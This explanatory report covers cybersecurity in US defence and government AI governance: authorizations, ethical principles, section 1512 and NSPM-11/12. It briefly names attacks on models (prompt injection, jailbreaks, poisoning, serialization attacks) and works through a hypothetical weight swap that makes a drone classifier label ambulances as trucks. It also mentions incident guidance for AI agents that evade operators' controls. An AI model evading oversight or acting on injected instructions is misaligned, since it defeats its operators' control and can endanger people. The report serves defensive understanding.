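# Cybersecurity principles in responsible AI governance for defence and government systems

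## What do security and responsible AI mean in a defence or government system?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence reports, plan supplies, answer staff questions and guide some weapons. Responsible AI is their name for the principles and procedures meant to keep this use lawful, reliable, traceable and under human authority. Many of the procedures come from cybersecurity, a much older discipline. Officials restrict access, protect the data, test the system and sign a formal approval before anyone relies on it. The United States has published more of its rules than other governments, so most of the vocabulary is American.

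An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI), but it keeps the existing legal definition and leaves older documents unchanged (full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). A September 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), gave the Department of Defense (DoD) the secondary title Department of War, but its legal name remains Department of Defense until Congress changes it.

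### The parts of an AI system

The Department of Defense (DoD) defines AI as the ability of a machine to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. This definition covers both the image classifier on a drone and the chatbot on an office computer. The department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), a manual for the staff who secure such systems, divides each system into two parts.

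One part is the model, which the department describes as an algorithm and a data set. The other is the infrastructure layer, the hosting environment that gives the model its computing power, storage and network connections. This may be a server on a base, a commercial cloud, a weapon or a small device in the field. The department compares the layer to a "security wrapper" because it also monitors for intrusions and gives staff the means to block them, respond and recover. A model by itself is little more than a file of numbers and some code to run it, so the systems around it have to handle logins, keep logs and block connections.

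Five further components matter for security. Training data is the material from which the model learns. The weights are the numbers that result from training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model, including any standing instructions from the developer. Retrieved documents supply information that the training left out. *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), a trade commentary in Federal News Network, explains that large language models, which read and write text, learn mostly from public data and lack information about a particular agency's mission. Teams therefore often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the agency's own files for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the weights. Tools are programs that the model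 can call, for example to query a database or send a message. A model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps is an AI agent.

Weights and training data clearly belong with the model, and the DoD lists both among the things staff must dispose of when they retire a system. The other three fall on both sides of the division. A retrieved document, for example, is stored in the infrastructure layer and travels over its network, but it also changes what the model writes.

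### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Congress defines information security in *§ 3552. Definitions* of the U.S. Code as protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each of these three terms has its own legal definition.

Confidentiality means preserving the authorised restrictions on who may see information. An AI system can breach it even if no one opens a file. The threats that the Department of Defense lists for systems under development include attacks that infer whether a particular item was in the training data. For example, if a navy trains a classifier on sonar recordings of foreign submarines, an outsider who can query the classifier might work out that a particular recording was in the training data, and so learn that the navy has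 recorded that submarine.

Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and it includes being able to show that information is authentic. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025), a former deputy assistant defense secretary for cyber policy notes that Chinese campaigns such as Volt Typhoon have broken into networks with the stolen credentials of legitimate users. The article warns that intruders could use the same techniques against AI systems inside the Pentagon, or against the companies that train and tailor them, to alter the systems' output, though it doesn't report that this has happened. A supply-planning model altered to underestimate fuel needs would keep producing plans that look normal.

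Availability means timely and reliable access to information. A model that ranks incoming aircraft for an air-defence crew is useless if its answer comes a minute late, whether hostile traffic or a failed server caused the delay. The supplier can also cut off access to a system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises a presidential memorandum that requires agencies to ensure that nobody, including the supplier, can switch off, weaken or alter AI on which US forces rely without the government's prior agreement.

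In a step called categorization, staff rate how much harm losing each of these would do, and the ratings determine how much protection the system needs. The Department of Defense's tailoring guide notes that confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns, but that the exact rating depends on the mission and the information involved. It also recommends that staff review the system's outputs at least every time the system comes up for reapproval. An assistant that began with unclassified manuals may by then be producing summaries that belong in a higher category.

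### Controls, least privilege and authorization

A security control is a required safeguard, such as multi-factor login or log review. The main American catalogue of controls is Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has a code, such as SI-4 for system monitoring or SC-5 for protection against denial of service. A baseline is the default set of controls for a system's category, and tailoring means adjusting that set to the particular system.

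The Department of Defense has marked which security controls for AI suit the infrastructure layer, which suit the model, and which suit both. Monitoring of systems in use applies to both. The list of people with physical access to the building applies only to the infrastructure layer, while the assessment of supply chain risk is listed under the model. An office can tailor the controls, but it cannot skip steps or take on unmanageable risk. The system's owner records each departure from the baseline in a security plan, and staff track open risks until they are closed.

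Least privilege is the rule that each person, program or AI agent gets only the access its task needs. President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order applies the rule to every access decision, on the assumption that a breach has probably already occurred. An AI system complicates this because the software itself has access. It usually runs under a service account, an identity that lets a program act on a user's behalf. An assistant that drafts supply requests needs to read stock levels but not personnel files, and it may not need permission to send the requests.

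NIST records two meanings of "authorization", and these documents use both. It can mean the access given to a user or program, or a senior official's decision to let a whole system run, called an authorization to operate (ATO). Under NIST's glossary entry *security authorization to operate*, the official, called the authorizing official, must "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation, based on an agreed set of controls. An ATO is therefore an accountable official's decision to accept the risk that remains. It is the second-to-last step in the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the US government's process for choosing, testing and approving controls. Monitoring follows and continues for as long as the system runs.

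The tailoring guide requires an ATO only for the infrastructure layer of an AI system and a lighter assessment for the model. Staff add evidence about the model (where it came from, how its developers trained it, and the results of scans and security tests) to the infrastructure layer's file, and the authorizing official decides on the system as a whole. An office that later puts a new model into an approved system typically won't need a new authorization, but the official makes the final decision.

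The Department of Defense also states that authorizing officials are not responsible for the model's performance, though performance figures should inform their judgment, so a system can hold a valid ATO and still give poor answers.

### National security systems and civilian systems

The U.S. Code defines a national security system as one whose function involves intelligence, national security cryptology, the command and control of military forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon. The definition also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, except those used for routine administration such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. Any system that handles classified information under permanent protection also qualifies. The definition includes systems that contractors run for an agency.

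Ownership therefore does not determine whether a system meets the definition. An unclassified chatbot that tells soldiers how much leave they have left would normally fall outside the definition even though the army runs it, while a contractor's model inside a missile falls within it.

NIST develops standards and guidelines for federal information that is not related to national security, while the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, does the equivalent work for national security systems and publishes its own instructions on categorization and control selection. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on AI and cybersecurity, kept this division. Its text in the Federal Register (2026) gives the committee 30 days to prioritise the defence of national security systems, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the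 DoD's information systems as a separate task with the same deadline.

The legal distinction between national security systems and other systems matters less inside the DoD than elsewhere, because an October 2023 memorandum requires the department's organisations to choose controls for all systems from the CNSS instruction. The controls for the leave chatbot and the missile therefore come from the same list, but the two systems have different categories and baselines.

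### Principles of responsible use

The US Department of Defense (DoD) adopted five ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020. According to the DoD's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months developing them, and they cover both combat and non-combat uses. The DoD reaffirmed the principles in a 2021 memorandum and redefined responsible AI in 2026. NATO's defence ministers released the alliance's own list in October 2021, as Paganini (2021) reported in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. NATO's six principles closely follow the American wording in places.

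| Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|
| **Responsible:** personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use | **Responsibility and accountability:** the same judgment and care, with clear human responsibility |
| **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | **Bias mitigation:** allies take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets |
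| **Traceable:** relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | **Explainability and traceability:** applications are appropriately understandable and transparent, with verification at NATO or national level |
| **Reliable:** each capability has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life | **Reliability:** the same, with robustness in place of effectiveness, and with established certification procedures |
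| **Governable:** the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | **Governability:** the same, with appropriate interaction between human and machine |
| No separate principle | **Lawfulness:** development and use comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable |

NATO's extra principle, lawfulness, is a smaller difference than it seems because the laws of war already bind American forces. Security appears by name only in each list's reliability principle, as something to test within the system's defined uses. The NATO strategy goes a little further by connecting that principle to protecting allied AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage" and recommending security certification for AI, with threat analysis and audits that stress-test systems.

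Neither list contains a number or threshold, so others must decide how much judgment is "appropriate" and how much testing is enough. NATO has given part of that job to its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, where the allies turn the principles into practical guidance.

### Which documents bind

Many documents in this field have similar titles but very different legal force. Statutes, which Congress passes, rank highest. For example, section 1512 of the annual defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 (reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*) requires a DoD policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats such as tampering with models, extracting them, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them.

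Presidential documents, such as executive orders and national security memoranda, come next. They direct the executive branch within the limits of statute, and a later president can withdraw them. For example, according to the White House, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security rescinded and replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

Departments then issue their own directives and instructions. The most important one for security approval is DoD Instruction 8510.01, which sets policy, assigns responsibilities and prescribes procedures for the RMF. The Department of Defense lists it among its AI resources. The ethical principles are also department policy, but they are far less specific.

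Control catalogues such as NIST's SP 800-53 get their force from the policies that tell agencies to use them, although these long, technical documents look like law to the engineers who have to work through them. For example, DoD staff select controls from the CNSS catalogue because department policy requires it.

The bottom level is voluntary guidance. The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* describes itself as voluntary. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI risks in general, also belongs here. Newcomers often confuse it with the mandatory RMF because the names are nearly the same.

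The tailoring guide is also nonbinding. The Department of Defense (DoD) lets its components decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible for a given AI system. The guide does cite binding policy, however, and every DoD system must still undergo assessment and authorization. A program office may decide against a control that the guide suggests for models, but it may not run the system without an authorization.

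## Why is security treated as a precondition for responsible AI?

The five ethical principles that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020 mention security only under reliability. Cybersecurity agencies in several countries give it a larger role, describing it as a precondition for keeping the other promises made about an AI system. The reasoning has four steps.

1. A promise about an AI system rests on evidence about one particular system. Testers measured its accuracy, lawyers reviewed it and an official accepted its risks, all on the basis of a given set of weights, software and settings.
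2. An intruder who can change the weights, data, logs or commands can turn it into a different system that keeps the old name and the old paperwork.
3. Evidence about the original system is a poor guide to how the altered one will behave.
4. A government can therefore rely on its promises only while it has good reason to think that nobody has made such a change. Security measures supply that reason.

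The Department of Defense already applies this reasoning to changes that its own staff make. When administrators fix a serious vulnerability in the servers under a model, data scientists must retest the model in case the fix has affected it. The rules for weapons are stricter. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the department's directive on weapons that find or attack targets with some independence, requires testers to check that critical safety features still work after later changes. If the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon change beyond what the approval covers, three senior officials must review the weapon again, before development and before fielding. (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of this directive within 90 days.) An intruder's change invalidates earlier test results just as much, but it triggers none of these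 checks because nobody reports it.

An unprotected AI system that nobody attacks keeps working as it did in testing, and its accuracy figure stays true, so it goes too far to say that no promise about a system holds without security. But the owner of an unprotected system has no good grounds for claiming that the figure is still true. The difference is small for a defence ministry, which has to vouch for the system in advance and has enemies with a motive to attack it.

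The argument also works better for integrity than for the other aims of security. Stealing a copy of the weights leaves the system unchanged, but the thief can use the copy to find inputs that fool the original. Prompt injection also leaves the approved weights and software unchanged, but the model follows the attacker's text. A check for unauthorised changes would detect neither attack, so a promise about the system's behaviour depends on whether the original tests included hostile inputs.

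### How governments state the claim

The broadest official statement of this view is in guidelines for developing AI securely, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 27 November 2023. The guidelines call cybersecurity a "necessary precondition" for the safety, resilience, privacy, fairness, efficacy and reliability of AI systems (full text in Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). According to the NCSC, the two agencies worked with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries, and agencies from 17 other countries agreed to endorse the guidelines.

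The agencies do not explain why security is a precondition when they make the claim. They give part of an argument later, in the advice on protecting models, where they warn that attackers may tamper with models, data or prompts during or after training and make the output untrustworthy. This supports the claim about reliability but does less to support the one about fairness. The agencies tell developers to test for safety and fairness before release, but they put those tests outside the scope of their guidelines. A developer could follow all the security advice and still not know whether the model is fair. The NCSC has also made a narrower claim, quoted in Computer Weekly, that security is an "essential pre-condition of AI system safety", which does not mention fairness or privacy.

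The Department of Defense is more cautious. In the security objectives part of its tailoring guide, it asks for data security at every stage of a model's life and warns that neglecting it may cause models to learn to make misinformed choices, produce biased outputs, or let unauthorised people see the model and how it reaches decisions. This treats poor security as one possible cause of bias, which is a weaker claim than that fairness requires security. The department also lists bias and drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data) beside data poisoning among the threats to models in use, although bias and drift can occur without an attacker. The guide sets no performance expectations and refers readers to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit for them.

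The guide is advisory, but other rules now rely on it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that limits teams developing proprietary software to AI services that meet the guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval.

Security can also crowd out other parts of responsible AI. The Department of Defense's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a web page for offices that plan to adopt AI, lists six self-assessment questions under risk management. Five are about cybersecurity risks, incidents, monitoring, guidance and audits, and the sixth is about who the authorizing official is. None covers whether the system is accurate enough for the job, though the page does link to the broader NIST AI Risk Management Framework.

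NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists security, paired with resilience, as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others are validity with reliability, safety, accountability with transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base on which the others, including security, rest. Accountability and transparency appear in a vertical box beside the rest because they relate to all of them.

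NIST defines security by the same three aims as federal law, and resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected events and, where necessary, "degrade safely and gracefully". It considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, and lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among the undesirable results of addressing some characteristics and neglecting others.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction seems more likely to affect the framework's passage on fairness than the one on security.

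The White House also treats security as one requirement among several in its June 2026 memorandum on national security AI. The policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance covers security and requires that systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the duties of commanders. Separating the two makes sense because encryption would not stop an agency from using its own system for unlawful surveillance.

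### What each of the five principles needs

Whether security is a precondition depends on the promise in question. The table takes the five American principles in turn.

| Principle | What it needs from security | What could happen otherwise | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible** | Logins and orders that reliably identify the person behind them | An intruder acts under an officer's name, and the officer gets the blame | Moderate: a login identifies who acted, but not whether they used good judgment |
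| **Equitable** | Training data and weights that outsiders cannot alter | An attacker makes the model err more often on one group of people | Weak: much bias arises without any attacker |
| **Traceable** | Intact logs, and intact records of data sources and model versions | An intruder edits the log, and auditors reconstruct events that never happened | Strong for the records, weak for staff's understanding of the technology |
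| **Reliable** | Proof that the system in use is the one that passed the tests, and resistance to hostile inputs | The test results describe a model that is no longer running | Strong: the principle itself requires security testing |
| **Governable** | An off switch that obeys only authorised people and works during an attack | An enemy blocks the switch, or uses it | Strong, provided that someone notices the misbehaviour |

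The link to security is weakest for equity. NIST divides bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutions and the wider society, computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, and human-cognitive bias comes from how people interpret a system's output. All three can occur without intent to discriminate. If a recruitment model learns from decades of records in which officers promoted few women, even perfect protection against tampering would not correct the bias in those records.

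Governability, by contrast, is hard to define without referring to security. It requires that the department can deactivate a system that misbehaves, while the White House requires that no company or adversary can disable a system that forces depend on. A single off switch can meet both requirements only if the system can tell authorised commands from all others. Without authentication, any improvement to the switch also makes sabotage easier.

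Security can conflict with traceability. The 2023 guidelines, in the text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advise developers to treat logs as sensitive data and to give users useful outputs without unnecessary detail that might help an attacker. Both precautions are sensible, but they reduce what outsiders can examine. The American principle avoids most of the conflict because it requires understanding only from "relevant personnel". A ministry that promised openness to the public or to parliament would face a harder choice.

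### A hypothetical classifier with altered weights

Suppose an air force fits an armed drone with an image classifier. The classifier labels vehicles in the drone's video and marks possible targets, and a human operator decides which of them to attack. Under the 2023 directive, this would be a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs testing and a legal review but normally no approval from the three senior officials. In testing, the classifier labels 9,400 of 10,000 images correctly, so the air force approves it at an accuracy of 94 per cent. Fifty of the images show ambulances, and the classifier recognises 47 of them.

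Some months later, an intruder uses a contractor's stolen password to replace the model's weights file. The model behaves as it did before, except that it labels every ambulance as a military truck.

The accuracy figure now describes a model that is no longer on the drone, but it would still look about right if someone checked it. The altered classifier would get 9,353 of the same 10,000 images right, or 93.5 per cent, and on a fresh set of images a difference of half a percentage point could easily be chance. Breaking accuracy down by type of vehicle, an option NIST mentions, would expose the problem at once, because the score for ambulances would have fallen from 47 out of 50 to zero.

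The drone's security authorization is still formally valid, but the official who granted it accepted the risk of a different model. The file contains the training history and scan results of weights that the drone no longer carries. The Department of Defense advises that a system should need a new authorization if its risk posture changes, but nobody knows that this drone's risk posture has changed.

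The legal review also no longer covers the weapon as modified. The Department of Defense's weapons directive requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies a weapon, and the review must address consistency with the law of war. That law gives ambulances special protection, but no lawyer has reviewed a classifier modified so that it labels them as military trucks for operators.

Accountability is more complicated. The operator and the commander still answer for the attack, but the directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do, and this operator's training covered the original classifier. To decide whether the operator used appropriate judgment, an investigator has to know what the operator had reason to believe. If the intruder also altered the logs, the investigator may never learn that the weights changed, and the operator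 may take the blame for an attack that a stolen password made likely.

Some safeguards still work after the intrusion. The operator can look at the video and reject the target, and the rules of engagement still apply. This is one reason the Department of Defense counts human responsibility for a system's use among the mitigations against threats to models.

The air force can also recover from the swap without repeating its tests. The 2023 guidelines, as published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advise developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the weights as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the drone's software recalculates the hash at every start and compares it with the recorded one, it will detect the swap, and staff can reload the original file from a backup. The 94 per cent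 figure then applies again, because the drone is carrying the model that the testers measured.

An intruder who can replace both the model and its recorded hash can defeat the hash check, so developers sign the hash with a secret key and guard the key. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the developers computed the hash, the check won't detect it, because the poisoned model on the drone will match the recorded hash.

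### Does security come first?

"Precondition" can mean that the other properties logically depend on security, that staff must deal with security before the others, or that security is one of several things a system needs.

In practice, security depends on reliability, traceability and accountability just as they depend on it, so it is not logically prior to them. The Department of Defense wants monitors to detect deviations from a model's expected, trained behaviour, which they can do only if earlier tests established what to expect. An authorizing official can accept a model's risks only if the developers have been transparent about how they trained it. Access can be unauthorised only if somebody has legitimate authority to grant it.

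NIST can treat validity as the foundation while the cybersecurity agencies choose security, because design, training and testing make a classifier accurate and security keeps others from degrading that accuracy. Securing a bad model does not make it useful. But if anyone can modify an accurate classifier, it may not stay accurate, and no ministry should rely on it where lives are at stake.

Security work has to start early, but some questions, such as a system's purpose, come before it. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies expect developers to be confident that AI is the right way to do a task before they assess particular designs. The Department of Defense cannot categorize a system until it knows what mission the system will serve. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, lawyers must complete a preliminary review before formal development begins.

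After that, security work overlaps with nearly everything. The department wants teams to start on data security plans before they buy anything, and it requires an authorized environment for both training and use. Before deployment, staff harden the model and then test its performance, so some evidence of accuracy comes after the main security work and goes into the file the official uses to decide. No department system may begin operating without a security authorization, which is probably why security feels like the precondition for everything else. Weapons must also pass operational testing and the final legal review, among other checks. An office chatbot isn't subject to the weapons directive's reviews, so its security authorization stands out more.

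Officials can also authorize a system whose security is far from complete. If they document their reasons, they can deploy a system with serious vulnerabilities that staff cannot fix in time, or accept the risk of not monitoring it. They can grant conditional authorization when the evidence for a system has gaps. The rules require an official to judge in advance that the security is good enough for the intended use, so the strength of the precondition depends on the quality of that judgment.

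The remaining, more modest reading is that adequate security is one of several things a system needs. It is the best supported of the three. It fits the table, where the link ranges from weak to strong, and it allows for a well-protected system that still does harm through its own errors or its owner's choices. NIST is now making the same assumption in its work on incident-handling advice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants that May, and it distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the institute is considering a revised response guide with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for the remaining harms. The second part would be unnecessary if every AI failure began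 with a security failure.

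## Which laws and policies require it, and of which systems?

Governments do not rely on a single law to make their AI secure. In the United States, the duty comes first from a general information security statute, which covers AI systems as it covers other information systems. Rules written specifically for AI add to it. Congress and the White House issued the main AI rules for defence between December 2025 and June 2026, and several of the documents they ordered are not yet public.

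The EU's AI law excludes military systems, and Australia's policy on government AI excludes the defence portfolio. Ordinary security rules still apply to defence systems in both places, so these exclusions mostly remove duties such as transparency and impact assessment.

### The general security statute

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of every US agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach would cause. The duty also covers systems that contractors run for the agency. Each year an inspector general or outside auditor evaluates the agency's security programme. The act applies to a language model on an agency's network because the model is an information system, although the act does not mention weights or prompts.

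The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees cybersecurity at civilian agencies, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency for civilian government, can issue binding directives to them. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence have equivalent powers over their own systems. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave CISA 30 days to release directives speeding up the defence of civilian systems.

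The order is much less strict with AI developers. It creates a voluntary framework for them to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any licensing or preclearance requirement.

### Section 1512 and the Department of Defense

Section 1512 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the defence secretary to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The act became law on 18 December 2025 and allowed 180 days, so the policy was due on 16 June 2026.

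The full text in AGORA gives the policy five subjects:

- protection against threats specific to AI
- security measures throughout a system's life
- use of frameworks that industry already recognises
- standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring
- training for the workforce

The threats listed in section 1512 include model serialization attacks, which exploit model file formats that can also carry program code. Staff who open such a file may unknowingly run an attacker's program. The list also covers data leakage, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and attacks through suppliers. A summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) adds data poisoning and counterfeit parts. Section 1512 uses neither term, but its list is only illustrative, so a policy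 could cover both.

The section applies to models as well as the systems around them. The department's current tailoring guide is advisory and calls for formal authorization only for the infrastructure layer. A department-wide policy could make the guide's suggestions about models mandatory, or it could just refer to the guide and change little.

Congress also required a report on how well the existing practices work, due to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. It must cover gaps in security, the use of unauthorised AI software and the risks of models from foreign countries of concern. The section does not require the department to publish the report or the policy, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that it missed the deadlines. The department's software instruction, which MeriTalk reported, is a small clue. It was approved on 31 August, eleven weeks after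 the policy was due, and still refers developers to the tailoring guide for AI security requirements.

Nearby sections of the same act are narrower. Section 1513 covers security requirements in procurement, section 1532 bans AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, and section 1533 creates a team to write a common assessment framework. For the intelligence agencies, the Congressional Research Service lists an order to remove DeepSeek from their systems, a requirement for testing standards, and guidance from the National Security Agency (NSA) on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

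### NSPM-11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It covers the DoD, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that develops, deploys or uses national security systems, which is a wider group of agencies than section 1512 covers.

**Adoption** directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and give staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. **Adaptation** directs them to start with commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers, and to use custom or in-house systems where security or the mission rules those out. **Assurance** requires testing of each system's confidentiality, integrity, availability, reliability and ability to work with other systems. It also contains the rule against suppliers switching off or altering AI that forces depend on. **Accountability** makes commanders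 and agency heads answerable for the limits on censorship, ideological bias and surveillance.

The pillars can conflict. A programme manager told both to deploy without delay and to test rigorously will sometimes have to choose, and the memorandum gives no order of priority. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects that agencies will probably turn all four pillars into contract terms.

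The memorandum defines "AI security" as applying appropriate protection across the "AI technology stack" to ensure confidentiality, integrity and availability, "from design through deployment". The stack includes chips, servers, cloud services, data pipelines, labelling, models and finished applications. This definition applies the familiar goals of information security to a longer list of things. It ends at deployment, whereas section 1512 covers the whole life cycle. However, the memorandum elsewhere calls for methods to sustain high-security AI systems.

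NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, usually called NSM-25, whose full title included "safety, security, and trustworthiness". NSM-25 came with a separate governance framework that banned some uses of AI in national security, such as removing human control over steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and set minimum safeguards for others. NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", which probably includes that framework. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions.

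### What NSPM-11 has produced so far

The memorandum left most of the detail to later documents. As of early December 2026, none of the three most relevant here appears to be public.

- **A governance policy for AI in national security systems.** The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) and OMB had to issue it by 3 September, and it should match the civilian rules as far as is appropriate.
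- **A revised directive on autonomous weapons.** The defense secretary had to issue it by 3 September. The 2023 directive remains the latest public text.
- **Baseline AI security practices.** The defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director had to submit them for White House review by 3 October, with publication to follow.

The two September documents are therefore either overdue or in force but unpublished. The security practices could have met their deadline and still be in review, because the memorandum sets no date for publishing them.

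Some of the relevant rules may be unpublished. Bloomberg reported, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing the change. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", instead of humans initiating them as they do now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

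The largest gap is the missing governance policy, which would identify risky uses of AI in national security systems and set safeguards for them, as OMB's AI memorandum does for other systems. Until that policy is issued, program managers in intelligence agencies have detailed rules for securing AI systems, but the public government-wide framework on what those systems may be used for has probably lapsed. The Constitution, statutes and each agency's own policies still apply.

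ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an October 2026 document containing ten voluntary practices for frontier model developers whose AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation. NIST linked the document to the 2025 AI Action Plan. The NSA helped to write it, but it is separate from the baseline practices.

### NSPM-12 and the general rules for national security systems

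The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which the president signed a week after NSPM-11, sets cybersecurity rules for all national security systems, including any AI system that meets the definition. It has more immediate force for security staff than NSPM-11. It replaced a directive from 1990 and a memorandum from 2022.

NIST's security standards now apply to national security systems as a minimum unless the CNSS decides otherwise. The CNSS can also issue binding directives to agencies. If a serious threat appears, the NSA director can order an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a system, including one that another organisation runs for the agency. Each agency must keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year. The framework also covers contractors that operate such systems for an agency (National Law Review,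 *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems*, 2026).

The CNSS had until 10 September 2026 to review all its policies and instructions, and has 90 days after the review to withdraw or reconcile them. If the review finished on the last permitted day, that period ends on 9 December. DoD staff choose security controls from one of those instructions, so the rules for a new military AI system could change while its engineers are still applying them.

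### Responsible AI has weaker backing

The DoD's responsible AI rules come from memoranda and strategies. The department issued ethical principles in 2020, a memorandum with six "tenets" in 2021 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. A new strategy in January 2026 added that responsible AI should use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

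In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the 2021 document that "it's not a department instruction" but something the department has signalled staff should implement. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

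The survey shows that the department treats the two kinds of rule differently. A team may not run its system without a security authorization, but it can apparently carry on if its requirements don't match the tenets. The office that supports the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Civilian agencies

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, is the main rule for US agencies' use of AI outside national security. It does not cover AI in national security systems. It does cover ordinary DoD systems such as the leave chatbot, although GAO notes that DoD does not have to submit the inventory of AI uses that other agencies submit.

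The memorandum concentrates on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A model that recommends whether to refuse a disability benefit would normally qualify, while one that sorts the agency's incoming mail would not. For high-impact uses an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment
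2. write an impact assessment
3. monitor it in use
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight, with a way to fail safely
6. offer a route of appeal to those affected
7. take feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Security is one of several concerns in the memorandum, which addresses it mostly through monitoring and leaves security controls to FISMA.

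The Department of Homeland Security gives its chief AI officer broader waiver powers. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, the department's directive, in force since September 2026, lets the officer waive any requirement in it, including the ban on certain kinds of mass monitoring. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer could lift the ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law, so it can't remove the security duties under FISMA, even for a system exempted from the monitoring ban.

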